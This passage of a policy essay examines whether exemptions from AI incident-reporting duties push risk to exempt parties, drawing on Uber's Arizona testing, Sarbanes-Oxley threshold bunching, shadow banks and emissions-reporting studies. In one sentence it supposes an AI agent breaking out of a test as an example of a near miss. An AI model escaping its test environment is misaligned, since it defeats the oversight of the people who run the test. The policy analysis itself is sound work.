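The permit cost $150, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, so the fee was plainly not Uber's motive for going without one. California posted the reports on a public website, and Simpson, in a statement for the group titled *Uber Refusing to Get Robot Car Permits to Keep Test Data Secret*, alleged that Uber wanted to avoid this publicity, though nobody outside the company can be sure.

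In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, said that when Uber arrived, the state's only rule specific to automated driving was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, should direct it if necessary. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the agency found Arizona's insufficient oversight had contributed to the crash.

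The evidence doesn't show that California's rules moved a death to Arizona. In the NTSB's account, Uber's own decisions played a large part. Uber cut the operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan. It might have made the same decisions in California. Waymo was also testing in Arizona at the time, although its parent company had a California permit, so companies had other reasons to go there. And Uber left California after a dispute over permission to test at all, of which the duty to report was only one part. The case shows that a company can move risky work within a day if it objects strongly enough to a rule, but not how many accidents a reporting duty alone would move.

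### When moving is worth the cost

A company has a reason to move only if the cost of reporting exceeds the cost of moving. The cost of reporting has four parts:

- paperwork, meaning the staff time needed to write the report and answer questions about it;
- liability, if the report helps someone to sue or fine the company;
- publicity, if customers or investors learn of the incident;
- follow-up regulation, if the report leads to an inspection or to stricter rules.

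Moving the work also costs money. The company must find a contractor or set up a new unit, share its secrets and give up some control, and it may lose customers.

If reports cost little, a company has almost no reason to move its deployments to an exempt subsidiary. Unlike a permit, an incident report costs nothing until there is an incident. To use invented figures, suppose that a deployment has a 2% chance of a reportable incident each year and that a report takes $15,000 of staff time. The expected cost is $300 a year, too little to justify setting up a subsidiary. But suppose also that one report in ten leads to a lawsuit that costs the company $20 million and that the plaintiffs could not have brought without the report. That adds $40,000 a year for each deployment. A company with a hundred deployments would then expect to save about $4 million a year by moving them, which might be enough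 for it to consider doing so.

Liability should discourage reporting only to the extent that the report increases it. If a self-driving car hits someone, the victim can sue whether or not the company tells the regulator. If an AI agent breaks out of a test and does no harm, a report may be the only way anyone outside the company would know. The incentive to avoid reporting could therefore be strongest for near misses, which are the events that reformers most want to make reportable since the Hugging Face breach.

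Evidence from related fields suggests that liability matters more to companies than paperwork. New York City's hiring law carries fines of at most $547,500 a year, but *Null Compliance* notes that a discrimination suit can cost far more, which gives employers a strong incentive not to find out whether their tools are biased. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies hide the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Both are examples of concealment. Hiding a document usually costs less than moving a project, so companies would probably try it first.

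*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a reporting duty as adding a cost equal to μρq, where q is the chance of an incident, ρ is the chance that a usable report reaches the regulator, and μ is what enforcement then costs the company. The larger μρ is, the more the company spends on preventing incidents, up to the point where it has removed all the risk it can. But the company could also escape that cost by moving to where the duty doesn't apply, so lawmakers who strengthen the duty to make companies more careful also give them more reason to leave.

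Lawmakers can soften the trade-off. California and New York already keep incident reports out of their public records, which reduces the harm a company suffers from publicity, and a safe harbour would reduce its liability. Neither measure has to make a company less careful about the incident itself, as long as the authority can still act on what it learns.

The AI Act's military and research exemptions give companies a much larger reason to move than an exemption from incident reporting alone would, because they remove all the costs of complying with the Act. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Most of this cost is unrelated to incident reporting.

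### How much risk leaks out

Economists who study carbon emissions have a simple measure of displacement, which works equally well for AI incidents:

Leakage rate = rise in harm among exempt parties ÷ fall in harm among covered parties

Imagine 100 deployments of AI systems, each with a 2% chance of an incident in a given year, so the expected number of incidents is 2. A new reporting duty makes developers more careful and cuts the rate to 1.5%. If every deployment stayed with a developer who must report, the expected number would fall to 1.5. But 20 deployments move to exempt parties, whose rate is 3%.

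The 80 that stay now produce 1.2 expected incidents (80 × 1.5%) and the 20 that moved produce 0.6 (20 × 3%), for a total of 1.8. Harm has fallen by 0.8 among covered parties and risen by 0.6 among exempt parties, so the leakage rate is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%.

| Case | Expected incidents, covered parties | Expected incidents, exempt parties | Total | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting duty | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | None |
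| Duty, and nobody moves | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0% |
| 20 relabelled, rate stays at 2% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 50% |
| 20 move, exempt rate 3% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 75% |
| 20 move, exempt rate 4% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 100% |

The authority receives reports only from covered parties. If it knew that there used to be 2.0 incidents a year, it would see 1.2 and conclude that incidents had fallen by 40%, when the true fall is 10%. It would see the same 1.2 in each of the last three cases. In the relabelling case, which is concealment, no deployment has become more dangerous, but 20 have missed out on the improvement. If the incident rate among exempt deployments is 4%, the reporting duty has not reduced total incidents, and above 4% it has increased them.

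The duty prevented 0.2 of the 0.5 incidents it could have prevented, so it lost 60% of its benefit, even though the leakage rate is 75%. The two figures differ because part of the fall in incidents among covered parties came only from 20 deployments moving away from them.

The result depends heavily on how careful the exempt parties are. If they had a rate of only 1%, perhaps because a cleared inspector watched them closely, the total would be 1.4, and the move would have made everyone safer. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* likewise found that partial regulation can leave more pollution than no regulation at all when the producers outside the rules are dirtier than those inside. For AI, nobody has measured how many deployments move or the rate among exempt parties.

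### What would count as evidence

Incident counts are a poor way to detect displaced risk, and it is easier to look for the movement of work. To distinguish an incident rate of 2.0% from one of 1.8% with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need data on more than 70,000 deployments before the law and as many after it, including exempt ones. Public databases don't provide that data. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that they rely on media coverage, miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

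One sign of avoidance is bunching, an unusual cluster just below a threshold. If many developers trained models with 9 × 10^25 operations and almost none with 1.1 × 10^26, and this pattern didn't exist before the law, avoidance would be the obvious explanation. But few developers are near that threshold, and a handful of models can cluster by chance. Bunching also can't show whether developers trained smaller models or only reported smaller numbers, and it doesn't measure harm.

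A before-and-after comparison with a control group is stronger. The researcher measures how much exempt parties grew after a law began and subtracts the growth of similar parties that the law could not have affected. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2012) used this kind of comparison in *Does Macro-Pru Leak?* and measured leakage of about a third in British bank lending. The state AI laws leave hardly anyone to serve as a control group. California's duty began a year before New York's, but the same few frontier developers operate in both states. Comparing defence contractors in countries with and without a reporting law might be more useful.

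Transfers within one company may be the most convincing evidence. If a company moves a project from a covered unit to an exempt one just after a reporting duty begins, and the staff, model and customers stay the same, there are few explanations other than the duty. Internal messages giving the reason would settle whether the duty caused the move. Uber's move is close to this case, since the same company had the same cars in two states a day apart. A researcher would still have to measure the accident rate before and after the transfer to know whether it made anyone less safe.

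Research on crime gives reason to doubt the view of some writers that displacement is nearly inevitable. People used to assume that burglars kept out of one street by better locks would go to the next. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, in which researchers looked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of cases. In 27% they found the opposite, as crime also fell in places or for targets the project had not covered. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls displacement perhaps the most consequential failure of risk-based AI rules, but its argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. Companies have lawyers and can plan further ahead than most burglars, so they may move more often. But safety can spread too, for example if an exempt contractor copies the tests that a covered developer has started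 running.

Growth in an exempt sector is the weakest evidence that an exemption has moved risk. Ringleb and Wiggins found that small firms multiplied in hazardous industries as liability rose, which fits the idea that large companies were handing off their dangerous work. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, replied that this was "not sufficient evidence". In Hamilton's model, higher liability can reduce the most efficient size of a firm, so new small firms enter the market even if no large company has handed off any work. Exempt AI sectors could also grow for other reasons. Cheaper computing lets more small developers train models, and an army worried about a war will buy more AI whether or not its suppliers have to report accidents.

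## Do companies stay small or change form to avoid financial reporting?

So few companies develop AI that a cluster of them just below a reporting threshold would not prove much. The US stock market has thousands of companies, and each must report its size every year, so economists can see what happens when a costly duty begins at a fixed size. The duty they have studied most comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies.

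### Section 404 and the $75 million threshold

Section 404 of the Act covers internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year, and Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test them too, which usually costs more.

The Act had no exemption for small companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, created one in 2003 by giving more time to companies with a "public float" below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors, managers or very large shareholders. The SEC then postponed the deadline repeatedly. Small companies have had to carry out the managers' assessment since 2007, but Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's test in 2010. They were treated differently because much of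 the cost is fixed and so weighs most on small firms, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) explains.

A company measures its float on a single day each year, the last business day of its second financial quarter, so it only needs to be small on that day. In the years that economists have studied, it was also much easier to come under the rule than to get out of it. From the end of 2005 until the SEC changed the rule in 2020, a company that had crossed the $75 million threshold could get out only if its float fell below $50 million, and before that the test was even stricter. A company approaching the threshold for the first time therefore had a strong reason to stay below it, while one that had already crossed it gained nothing by falling back to $70 million.

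Exempt companies still have to publish accounts, but they avoid an outside check on the system that produces those accounts, so the exemption is more like being excused from a safety audit than from incident reporting.

### How companies stayed below the threshold

*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) examines whether exempt companies limited their growth to stay exempt. A 2008 draft of the paper compares exempt companies with companies that had to comply, between June 2003 and December 2005. All had a market value of $150 million or less. The draft then subtracts the difference between similar groups in 1999 to 2001, before the Act. The sample has 6,946 observations, each covering one company for one year.

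Exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float below $75 million a year later. The draft also examines how they stayed below that threshold, comparing larger exempt companies with smaller ones. In the table, "larger" companies are those with a float of at least $45 million, which were most at risk of crossing $75 million.

| Behaviour of exempt companies | Estimated change |
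|---|---|
| Investment | Lower by 3.3% of total assets among larger companies |
| Paying cash to shareholders | 1.9 points more likely, and a further 3.2 points among larger companies |
| Number of shares held by outsiders | About 4% lower among larger companies |
| Bad news as a share of good and bad news, second quarter | 28.9 points higher |
| Earnings above those of a year earlier, second quarter | 5.4 points less likely |

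The last two rows are the strangest, because companies normally want their share price to rise. An exempt company near the threshold had a reason to want a low price on one particular day, and its bad news tended to come out in the quarter that ended on that day. The bad-news result comes from only 175 observations, so its exact size is uncertain. Gao and colleagues also expected exempt companies to sell fewer new shares, but found no reliable effect after controlling for other differences between the companies.

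The researchers could not tell why managers wanted to keep their companies small. A manager might be saving shareholders the cost of an audit that wasn't worth the money, or might be protecting personal perks from an auditor. If an AI developer stayed below a reporting threshold, outsiders would likewise struggle to tell whether it was avoiding paperwork or scrutiny.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, measured the effect of the rule that the companies were avoiding. He compared companies with a public float just above $75 million to companies just below it, which should be alike in most other ways. But the two groups would differ if some companies had deliberately moved below the threshold. Iliev therefore used each company's float in 2002, before anyone knew that the threshold would matter for section 404, to predict which side it would be on in 2004. The sample was small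 (301 companies).

Complying with section 404 raised audit fees by 98%, according to Iliev's results as summarized in a 2022 draft by Ewens, Xiao and Xu. It also made companies report profits more cautiously, which was one of the law's aims, but on balance it lowered the market value of small firms. *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* (Dharmapala, 2016) puts Iliev's estimate at about 4%, the extra return on the shares of small firms that received the temporary exemption. For a company worth $75 million, that is $3 million, enough to make a manager think about how to stay below the threshold.

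### How a bunching estimate works

Bunching is easy to see on a chart but harder to measure, because a researcher has to estimate how many firms would have been near the threshold without the rule. The usual method is to assume that firm sizes would otherwise follow a smooth curve, fit that curve to the firms far from the threshold, and use it to predict how many would be close to it.

*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) uses about 161,000 statements of public float, which a program collected from company filings for 1993 to 2015. The analysis sorts companies with floats between $50 million and $150 million into groups $1 million wide. It fits a curve to the number of companies in each group, leaving out those from $66 million to $83 million, where the threshold might have distorted the counts, and then compares the curve with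 the actual counts.

For 2003 to 2015, the curve predicts 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million, but there were 151 more than that, or about 13%. There was no such excess before 2003, so it doesn't seem to have an unrelated cause.

The excess can also be converted into dollars. The nine groups below the threshold should have held 1,121 ÷ 9, or about 125 observations each. Dividing the excess by that number gives

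151 ÷ 125 ≈ 1.2

so the extra companies would fill about 1.2 groups, each $1 million wide. If every company that could gain by shrinking had done so, the extra companies would all have come from the first $1.2 million above the threshold. No company would have given up more than that.

The 2016 version of the study found a larger excess, of 257 observations. Its main estimate included companies that had already crossed the threshold and so had no reason to avoid it, but the final version leaves them out. In the 2016 version, the larger of two clusters of companies was between $69 million and $71 million, rather than right at the threshold. Dharmapala suggests that many companies left a margin for error because they can't fully control their share price. At $70 million, the price can rise by 7% before the company crosses the threshold.

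An analyst who looked only at companies with a float of $74 million would have missed most of this avoidance. If AI developers were avoiding the 10^26-operation threshold in the state laws, they might also stop some way below it, though they can control the size of a training run much better than a company can control its share price.

Almost all of the bunching took place between 2003 and 2009. It nearly disappeared from 2010 to 2015, even though Congress had just made the exemption permanent, probably because staying small no longer saved companies as much. A new auditing standard in 2007 was meant to make the auditor's test cheaper, and from the same year small companies had to do the managers' assessment anyway. Dharmapala concludes that the results cast doubt on claims that the rules are very burdensome, at least in the later years, but also warns that little bunching could mean either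 that complying costs little or that shrinking costs a lot.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, tried to separate those two explanations by putting a price on shrinking. They looked at three thresholds, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million of public float, each of which brings extra duties, and found bunching below all of them. Their 2022 draft sets out the method in steps, which for the $75 million threshold are as follows:

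1. Compare the sizes of companies in 2003 to 2007 with their sizes before the rule.
2. From the difference, find the "marginal" company, the one that would be equally well off shrinking or complying. Its float would have been about $95 million without the rule.
3. Work out what that company would have to do to get down to $75 million. Replacing shares with debt would raise its debt by 10.8 percentage points as a share of its financing.
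4. Use earlier research on the cost of carrying too much debt to put a price on that change. The answer is about $122,000 a year.

Since the marginal company is indifferent, complying must cost it about $122,000 a year as well, net of any benefits such as cheaper borrowing or more trusting investors. In surveys, companies of similar size reported a median cost of about $510,000 a year, roughly four times as much. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the survey figure ignores any benefits, but Ewens and colleagues also point out that companies may exaggerate their costs when they hope for an exemption. AI developers may do the same when lawmakers ask what a reporting duty would cost them.

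The estimate that a marginal company would give up $20 million of float seems to contradict Dharmapala's estimate of $1.2 million. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies treat companies that don't respond. Many companies just above the threshold stayed there, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the rule or couldn't adjust in time. Ewens and colleagues allow for this, so they can find that a few companies were willing to give up a lot of float while most did nothing. They also use only the years when bunching was strongest. The published article estimates that each set of rules cost companies near the thresholds between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value. The burden was therefore real, but only a small minority of companies changed size to escape it.

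### Did the companies do anything differently?

The studies differ on whether companies that stayed small also invested less. Gao and colleagues found that they did. Ewens and colleagues found no significant change in investment, profitability or total assets, but they did find higher debt, larger payments to shareholders and more bad news in the second quarter.

The comparison by Ewens and colleagues is probably better, because it compares companies just below a threshold with companies just above it. Gao and colleagues found that exempt companies as a group invested less than companies that had to comply, but the two groups differed greatly in size, with median floats of about $25 million and $91 million, so other changes in those years could have affected them differently. However, Ewens and colleagues studied a narrow band of companies, so they might have missed a modest cut in investment.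 They also doubt that companies could lower their share price by reporting poor second-quarter earnings, since most announce those earnings after the day they measure their float. Gao and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that share prices tend to move before earnings come out.

This disagreement matters for telling whether companies displaced activity or concealed it. If a company gives up a new factory to stay below $75 million, somebody else may build it, which would be displacement. If the company instead borrows money, buys back some of its shares and builds the factory anyway, that is concealment, because the same company is doing the same work with less outside checking. The better evidence suggests that most of the avoidance near the $75 million threshold was concealment.

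### Leaving the reporting system altogether

A company can also stop reporting altogether. US rules allow a company with few enough registered shareholders to "go dark", which means withdrawing from the SEC's reporting system while investors continue to trade its shares. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Sarbanes-Oxley Hurt Shareholders and Hide Poor Management?* reports that 198 firms went dark in 2003, up from 67 the year before. The steel manufacturer Niagara Corp. announced in April 2004 that it was going dark, minutes after reporting healthy growth in sales and earnings.

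*Why do firms go dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) attributed most of the rise in companies going dark to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which had made reporting more expensive. Many of these companies were in financial trouble or had poor prospects. But the study also found signs that some controlling insiders took their companies dark to protect the private benefits they drew from control. Share prices fell sharply when companies went dark, perhaps because investors were reacting to the loss of information or suspected that the insiders had something to hide.

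The median market value of these companies was about $4 million, according to Gao and colleagues, who cite figures from Leuz and colleagues. Most were therefore far below the $75 million threshold and did not yet have to comply with section 404. Some may have left because other parts of the Act already applied to them, or because they could not yet know that their exemption would become permanent. A temporary exemption may do little to keep companies in a reporting system if they expect the exemption to end.

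Going dark is an almost pure case of concealment, because the company stops reporting but keeps the same factory, managers and shareholders.

The evidence on companies that leave the stock market completely is mixed. Dharmapala's 2016 paper cites research by Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, who found that after the Act small US companies became more likely to sell themselves to private buyers. Ewens and colleagues found no significant effect of regulatory costs on decisions to go private. They suggest this is because a company already on the market has paid many of the costs and can't get them back.

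The draft did find an effect on companies that had not yet listed on the stock market. Among 21,066 firms with venture capital backing, a large rise in regulatory costs (one standard deviation) went with a 7% lower likelihood of listing. But listings had been falling for other reasons, and the draft estimates that removing the Sarbanes-Oxley rules would have raised the yearly chance of a listing only from 0.95% to 0.96%. Many of the firms that might have listed were small enough to be exempt.

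Many European countries make private companies publish accounts even if they have no outside shareholders, but let small ones publish less. A company typically counts as small if it stays within two of three limits, on assets, sales and staff. In *Size Management by European Private Firms to Minimize Proprietary Costs of Disclosure*, Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018) found that companies managed their size to stay below such limits, and concluded that the companies wanted to keep information from competitors. Companies that exceed the limits often must also have their accounts audited, so secrecy may not be the only motive.

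If developers mainly worry about competitors seeing what they disclose, confidential AI incident reports, like those in California and New York, should give them little reason to stay small. But the safety frameworks that large developers must publish might give them a reason.

### When mortgage lending changed hands

Companies near $75 million could avoid section 404 without handing their business to anyone else. American mortgage lending is a clearer case of business moving to less regulated firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tightened the rules for banks, and lenders that don't take deposits, which economists call shadow banks, took over much of the market. These lenders must still obey consumer protection laws, but many of the rules for banks don't apply to them.

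Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, report that shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. To find out why, they compared places where regulation of local banks increased more with places where it increased less. Banks lent less where the new burdens were heavier, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Using a model of the market, they attributed about 60% of the shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to better technology, such as online applications.

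Those rules did much more than require reporting. They included higher capital requirements, which make a bank fund more of its lending with its shareholders' money, and stricter treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments. Banks also faced expensive lawsuits over earlier loans, and some got a tougher supervisor. Each of these can make every loan less profitable. A duty to report a loan that went wrong would reduce profits far less, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of what a reporting duty alone would do.

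The shadow bank figure measures how much of the shadow banks' growth came from regulation, not how much of the banks' lost lending reappeared elsewhere, so it is not a leakage rate. It also counts loans rather than harm, and a loan from a shadow bank might be riskier or safer than the bank loan it replaced. The study of British banks by Aiyar and colleagues also measured lending, and it concerned capital requirements.

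Mortgage business could move easily to exempt lenders because they already existed, sold almost the same product, and were easy for customers to switch to. If the same conditions held for AI developers and the exemption saved them enough money, customers could move to exempt developers because they charged less, without any company deciding to evade the law.

### What the exemption saves, and what it costs

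Cost is a strong argument for exempting small companies. According to RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, among companies worth less than $75 million in 2004, median audit fees were 1.14% of revenue for those that filed reports on their internal controls and 0.79% for those that didn't. The difference of 0.35 percentage points comes to $175,000 a year for a company with $50 million in revenue. Among companies worth more than $1 billion, the difference was only 0.06 points. The small companies that filed may have differed from those that didn't in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with much of the cost being fixed.

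Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* gives the general economic argument for exempting small companies. As a company grows, complying with a rule costs less relative to its size, while the benefit of its compliance generally rises in proportion to its size. Below some size, the rule therefore costs more than it is worth, and an exemption makes sense even if a few companies shrink to qualify for it.

The benefits are harder to measure. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed research on the whole Act and found that the quality of financial reporting seemed to have improved, though the evidence that the Act caused this was weak. It found the research on the Act's overall effect on society inconclusive. The case against the exemption is also incomplete, because studies of companies near the threshold show that some avoided the rule, but not that those companies went on to commit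 more fraud or lose more of their investors' money.

Exempt companies may also have suffered from a rule that didn't apply to them. *Costs All Around* (Xu, 2020) found evidence that the new duties overstretched audit firms, which then had to favour some clients over others, to the detriment of small companies. This is a spillover rather than displacement, because no activity moved. If the rule makes exempt companies worse off, they are a poor control group, because the difference between them and covered companies no longer measures the rule's effect on covered companies.

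In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption from the auditor's test to most companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue and a public float below $700 million. For many companies, the threshold that matters is now $100 million of revenue rather than $75 million of float. Companies may respond differently to the revenue threshold, and the earlier studies can't show whether they do, because their data end in 2018 or before.

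### Would AI developers stay below a revenue threshold?

Under the US state laws on AI, a frontier developer that stays below $500 million in revenue must still report incidents, but it avoids other duties, such as the yearly audit in Illinois. That audit is the closest match to section 404(b), because the developer pays a fixed cost every year whether or not anything goes wrong. If the revenue threshold causes bunching, the audit is a more likely reason than the duty to report. New York fines only large developers for failing to report, which could add to the incentive there.

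Revenue is harder to adjust than public float. A company can lower its float by borrowing money to buy back shares, without losing customers. To lower its revenue, it must usually turn customers away or delay their payments. Ewens and colleagues chose to study float at the $700 million threshold partly because they considered revenue much harder to manipulate. If a developer shrank by the same proportion as their marginal company, which went from $95 million to $75 million, it would hold its revenue to $500 million under the state laws when it could have earned about $630 million. That is a loss of about $130 million in sales, far more than most audits would cost.

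Companies do sometimes manage their revenue to stay under a threshold when the threshold is low and the sums are small. In Spain, firms cluster just below €6 million in revenue, above which the tax authority watches them more closely. An AI developer might delay a $5 million contract until January if that kept it under the threshold for the year. But this would help only a developer already very close to the threshold, and one whose sales are growing fast would stay exempt for at most another year.

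The state laws also count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a company can't get below the threshold by splitting in two. Under these laws, a developer's status can change with its previous year's revenue, whereas the SEC's rule before 2020 made it hard for a company to lose its status once it had crossed the threshold. Copying that rule would keep large developers covered when their revenue temporarily dips below the threshold, but it would also give developers near the threshold more reason not to cross it.

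The biggest difference is in what the threshold measures. Public float is the value of the shares that outsiders own, so it limits how much those shareholders can lose if the accounts are false. It is therefore a sensible way to decide which companies need an auditor's test, and it supports Bradford's assumption that the benefits of a rule grow with the size of the company. Revenue does not limit the harm an AI model can do. A developer with $20 million in sales, or none, could train a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers, and most of the losses would fall on people who never did business with the developer.

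## Do environmental reporting exemptions move pollution?

An AI developer's revenue is a poor guide to the harm its models could do, but some environmental laws base their reporting thresholds on the harm itself. Since 2010, the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required industrial sites to report their greenhouse gas emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if those emissions cause as much warming as at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year. The EPA publishes the figures. The roughly 8,000 sites that report produce about half of the country's emissions. The program doesn't limit emissions, so it is the closest known test of what a reporting duty does on its own.

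### What happened at the plants that had to report

Researchers usually can't see what exempt sites do, because those sites don't report. Power plants are an exception, because plants of every size were already sending emissions data to the Department of Energy, and anyone willing to find and clean the data could use them. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, therefore had figures for both reporting and exempt plants from before and after the program began.

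They followed 2,055 plants that burned coal, oil or gas, using nine years of data between 2004 and 2018. They calculated each plant's emission rate, the amount of CO2 it released per unit of electricity. They then took the change in this rate at reporting plants from 2010 onwards and subtracted the change at exempt plants.

On this measure, rates at reporting plants fell by 7.1%, or about 130 pounds of CO2 per megawatt-hour. Other versions of the calculation gave falls from just under 4% to just over 10%. The odds of a plant switching its main fuel rose 55% more at reporting plants than at exempt ones. Plants owned by S&P 500 companies cut their rates by about 11% more than the others did, which suggests that investor pressure played a part.

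Cheap natural gas could explain some of this. Gas prices fell relative to coal in the same years, and switching to gas may be easier for a big coal plant than for a small oil-fired one that runs only on the hottest days. Yang and colleagues reply that the threshold is arbitrary, so cheap gas shouldn't affect a coal plant just above it differently from a similar plant just below. But their comparison includes plants of every size. The average plant in the sample produced nearly 50 times as much electricity as a typical plant emitting 25,000 tonnes would, so the plants that had to report differed from the exempt ones in much more than their duty to report.

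If the program caused the fall, it did so through publicity. The power plants' emissions were already public in principle, but the program made them much easier to find and compare. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2019) found that emissions from industrial sites under the same program fell by 7.9% after the EPA published the data. Measuring emissions without publishing them seemed to have no effect. Operators apparently compared their sites with those of their peers and worried about future laws.

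California and New York keep AI incident reports confidential, so developers should feel less pressure than the power companies did to become safer, but also have less reason to move work to where incidents need not be reported.

### Did owners make their exempt plants dirtier?

Many power companies own both large plants that must report and small ones that are exempt. To improve its published figures, such a company could run its reporting plants more cleanly and let its exempt plants get worse. Yang and colleagues looked for this by comparing companies that owned at least one reporting plant with companies that owned none.

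| Emission rate measured | Observations (one company in one year) | Change, simpler version | Change, comparing each company with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of a company's plants | 744 | Up 17%, but could be chance | Up 7%, but could be chance |
| Its exempt plants only | 407 | Up 74% | Up 28%, but the evidence is weak |

The paper gives the last two rises as 56% and 25%. These are coefficients from a regression that uses logarithms, and such coefficients are close to percentage changes only when they are small. A coefficient of 0.556 corresponds to a rise of e^0.556 − 1, or about 74%.

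Yang and colleagues reason that if reporting plants got cleaner while companies as a whole did not, the exempt plants must have got dirtier. The second row seems to confirm this. A later version by Yang, Muller and Liang, in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, also concludes that companies moved emissions between their plants to improve the published figures. If they are right, a reporting duty alone was enough to displace pollution, so the finding is worth checking carefully.

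The comparison depends on very few companies. The company owned a reporting plant in 93% of the 744 observations, which leaves about 52 observations of companies that didn't, or around six companies in each year of data. If two or three of those six happened to get cleaner after 2010, for example by closing an old oil plant, the other companies' exempt plants would look worse by comparison.

The figures are also for emission rates, which can rise when total emissions don't. If a company runs a small gas plant less often and only in short bursts, the plant may burn more fuel per unit of electricity, so its rate rises while its total emissions fall. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary for general readers, didn't make this distinction clear. It reported that emissions "rose at least 25 percent" at some small plants and that companies appeared to have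 shifted production to them. The paper's estimates are of rates and don't show how much electricity production moved between plants.

A company's average can also change when it buys or sells plants. If it sells its cleanest exempt plant, the average rate of the exempt plants it keeps will rise, even though no plant has become dirtier.

The size of the exempt plants is perhaps the best reason for doubt. The average company in the sample owned about four reporting plants and 1.4 exempt ones. If each reporting plant cut its rate by 130 pounds and produced the sample's average output, the four together would emit about 310,000 fewer tonnes a year. But an exempt plant has to start reporting once it reaches 25,000 tonnes. Even if the exempt plants had emitted nothing before, they could add no more than 35,000 tonnes (1.4 × 25,000) and stay exempt. The leakage rate, measured in tonnes, could therefore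 be at most about

35,000 ÷ 310,000 ≈ 11%

This is a rough calculation from averages, and particular companies could differ. But it suggests that small plants can't have cancelled out the improvement at large ones, so something else must explain why the study found no company-wide fall. There may be too little data to detect one. When each company is compared with itself, the company-wide result is consistent with anything from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 24%. A few large plants with mismatched names could also have been counted as exempt, because the researchers identified reporting plants by matching names and locations.

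Plants did not bunch just below the threshold either. Yang and colleagues plotted plants by their emissions in 2007, 2009, 2010 and 2012 and saw no break there. The rules gave owners little reason to keep emissions just under the threshold. A site that has started reporting can stop only after five years in a row below 25,000 tonnes, or three in a row below 15,000. Some power plants must report whatever their size because they are covered by other federal programs, such as the Acid Rain Program.

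The reporting duty probably made large plants somewhat cleaner. Some owners may have let their exempt plants get dirtier, but the evidence for this is weak and the amount of CO2 was probably small.

The greenhouse gas threshold limits displacement because any plant that takes on enough pollution loses its exemption. Computing thresholds in AI laws don't limit displacement this way. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays exempt under the US state laws no matter how many people use it or how much harm it does.

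### Chemicals that drop out of the record

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, makes factories publish what they do with about 650 toxic chemicals. Its thresholds are more like those in AI law because they don't measure harm directly. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much environmental regulation, says in its critique *Toxics Release Inventory* that a company must report a chemical only if it has at least 10 employees and, in a year, makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical or uses 10,000 pounds in some other way.

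These limits are based on how much of a chemical a company handles, rather than how much it releases. A factory that uses 9,000 pounds of a solvent and lets all of it evaporate is exempt, while one that uses a million pounds and captures nearly all of it must report. The limit on employees is even less related to the harm, since a firm with nine workers is exempt however much it handles.

A threshold like this can also make pollution appear to fall when it has hardly changed. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 4,000 pounds of it into the air, then uses 9,900 pounds the next year and releases 3,900. Its releases fall by only 2.5%, but its reported releases fall to zero. This can happen even if the factory was not trying to avoid the rule. *What do we really know* (Bennear, 2008) used Massachusetts data to examine how far reporting thresholds undermine the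 conclusions about falling pollution that regulators, academics and campaigners draw from the inventory.

Lowering a reporting threshold requires more sites to report, but it doesn't necessarily make them pollute less. In January 2001, the EPA cut the threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100. Preliminary comparisons found no sign that lower thresholds for lead and mercury had reduced pollution. But newly covered sites had no earlier reports to compare with, so these comparisons would have missed any cleanup before a site's first report.

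In December 2006, the EPA instead let more sites use a short form, which names a chemical but gives no quantities. Until then, for most chemicals, a site could use this form only if its yearly waste contained no more than 500 pounds of the chemical. The EPA raised that limit to 5,000 pounds, as long as the site released no more than 2,000 pounds of the chemical into the environment.

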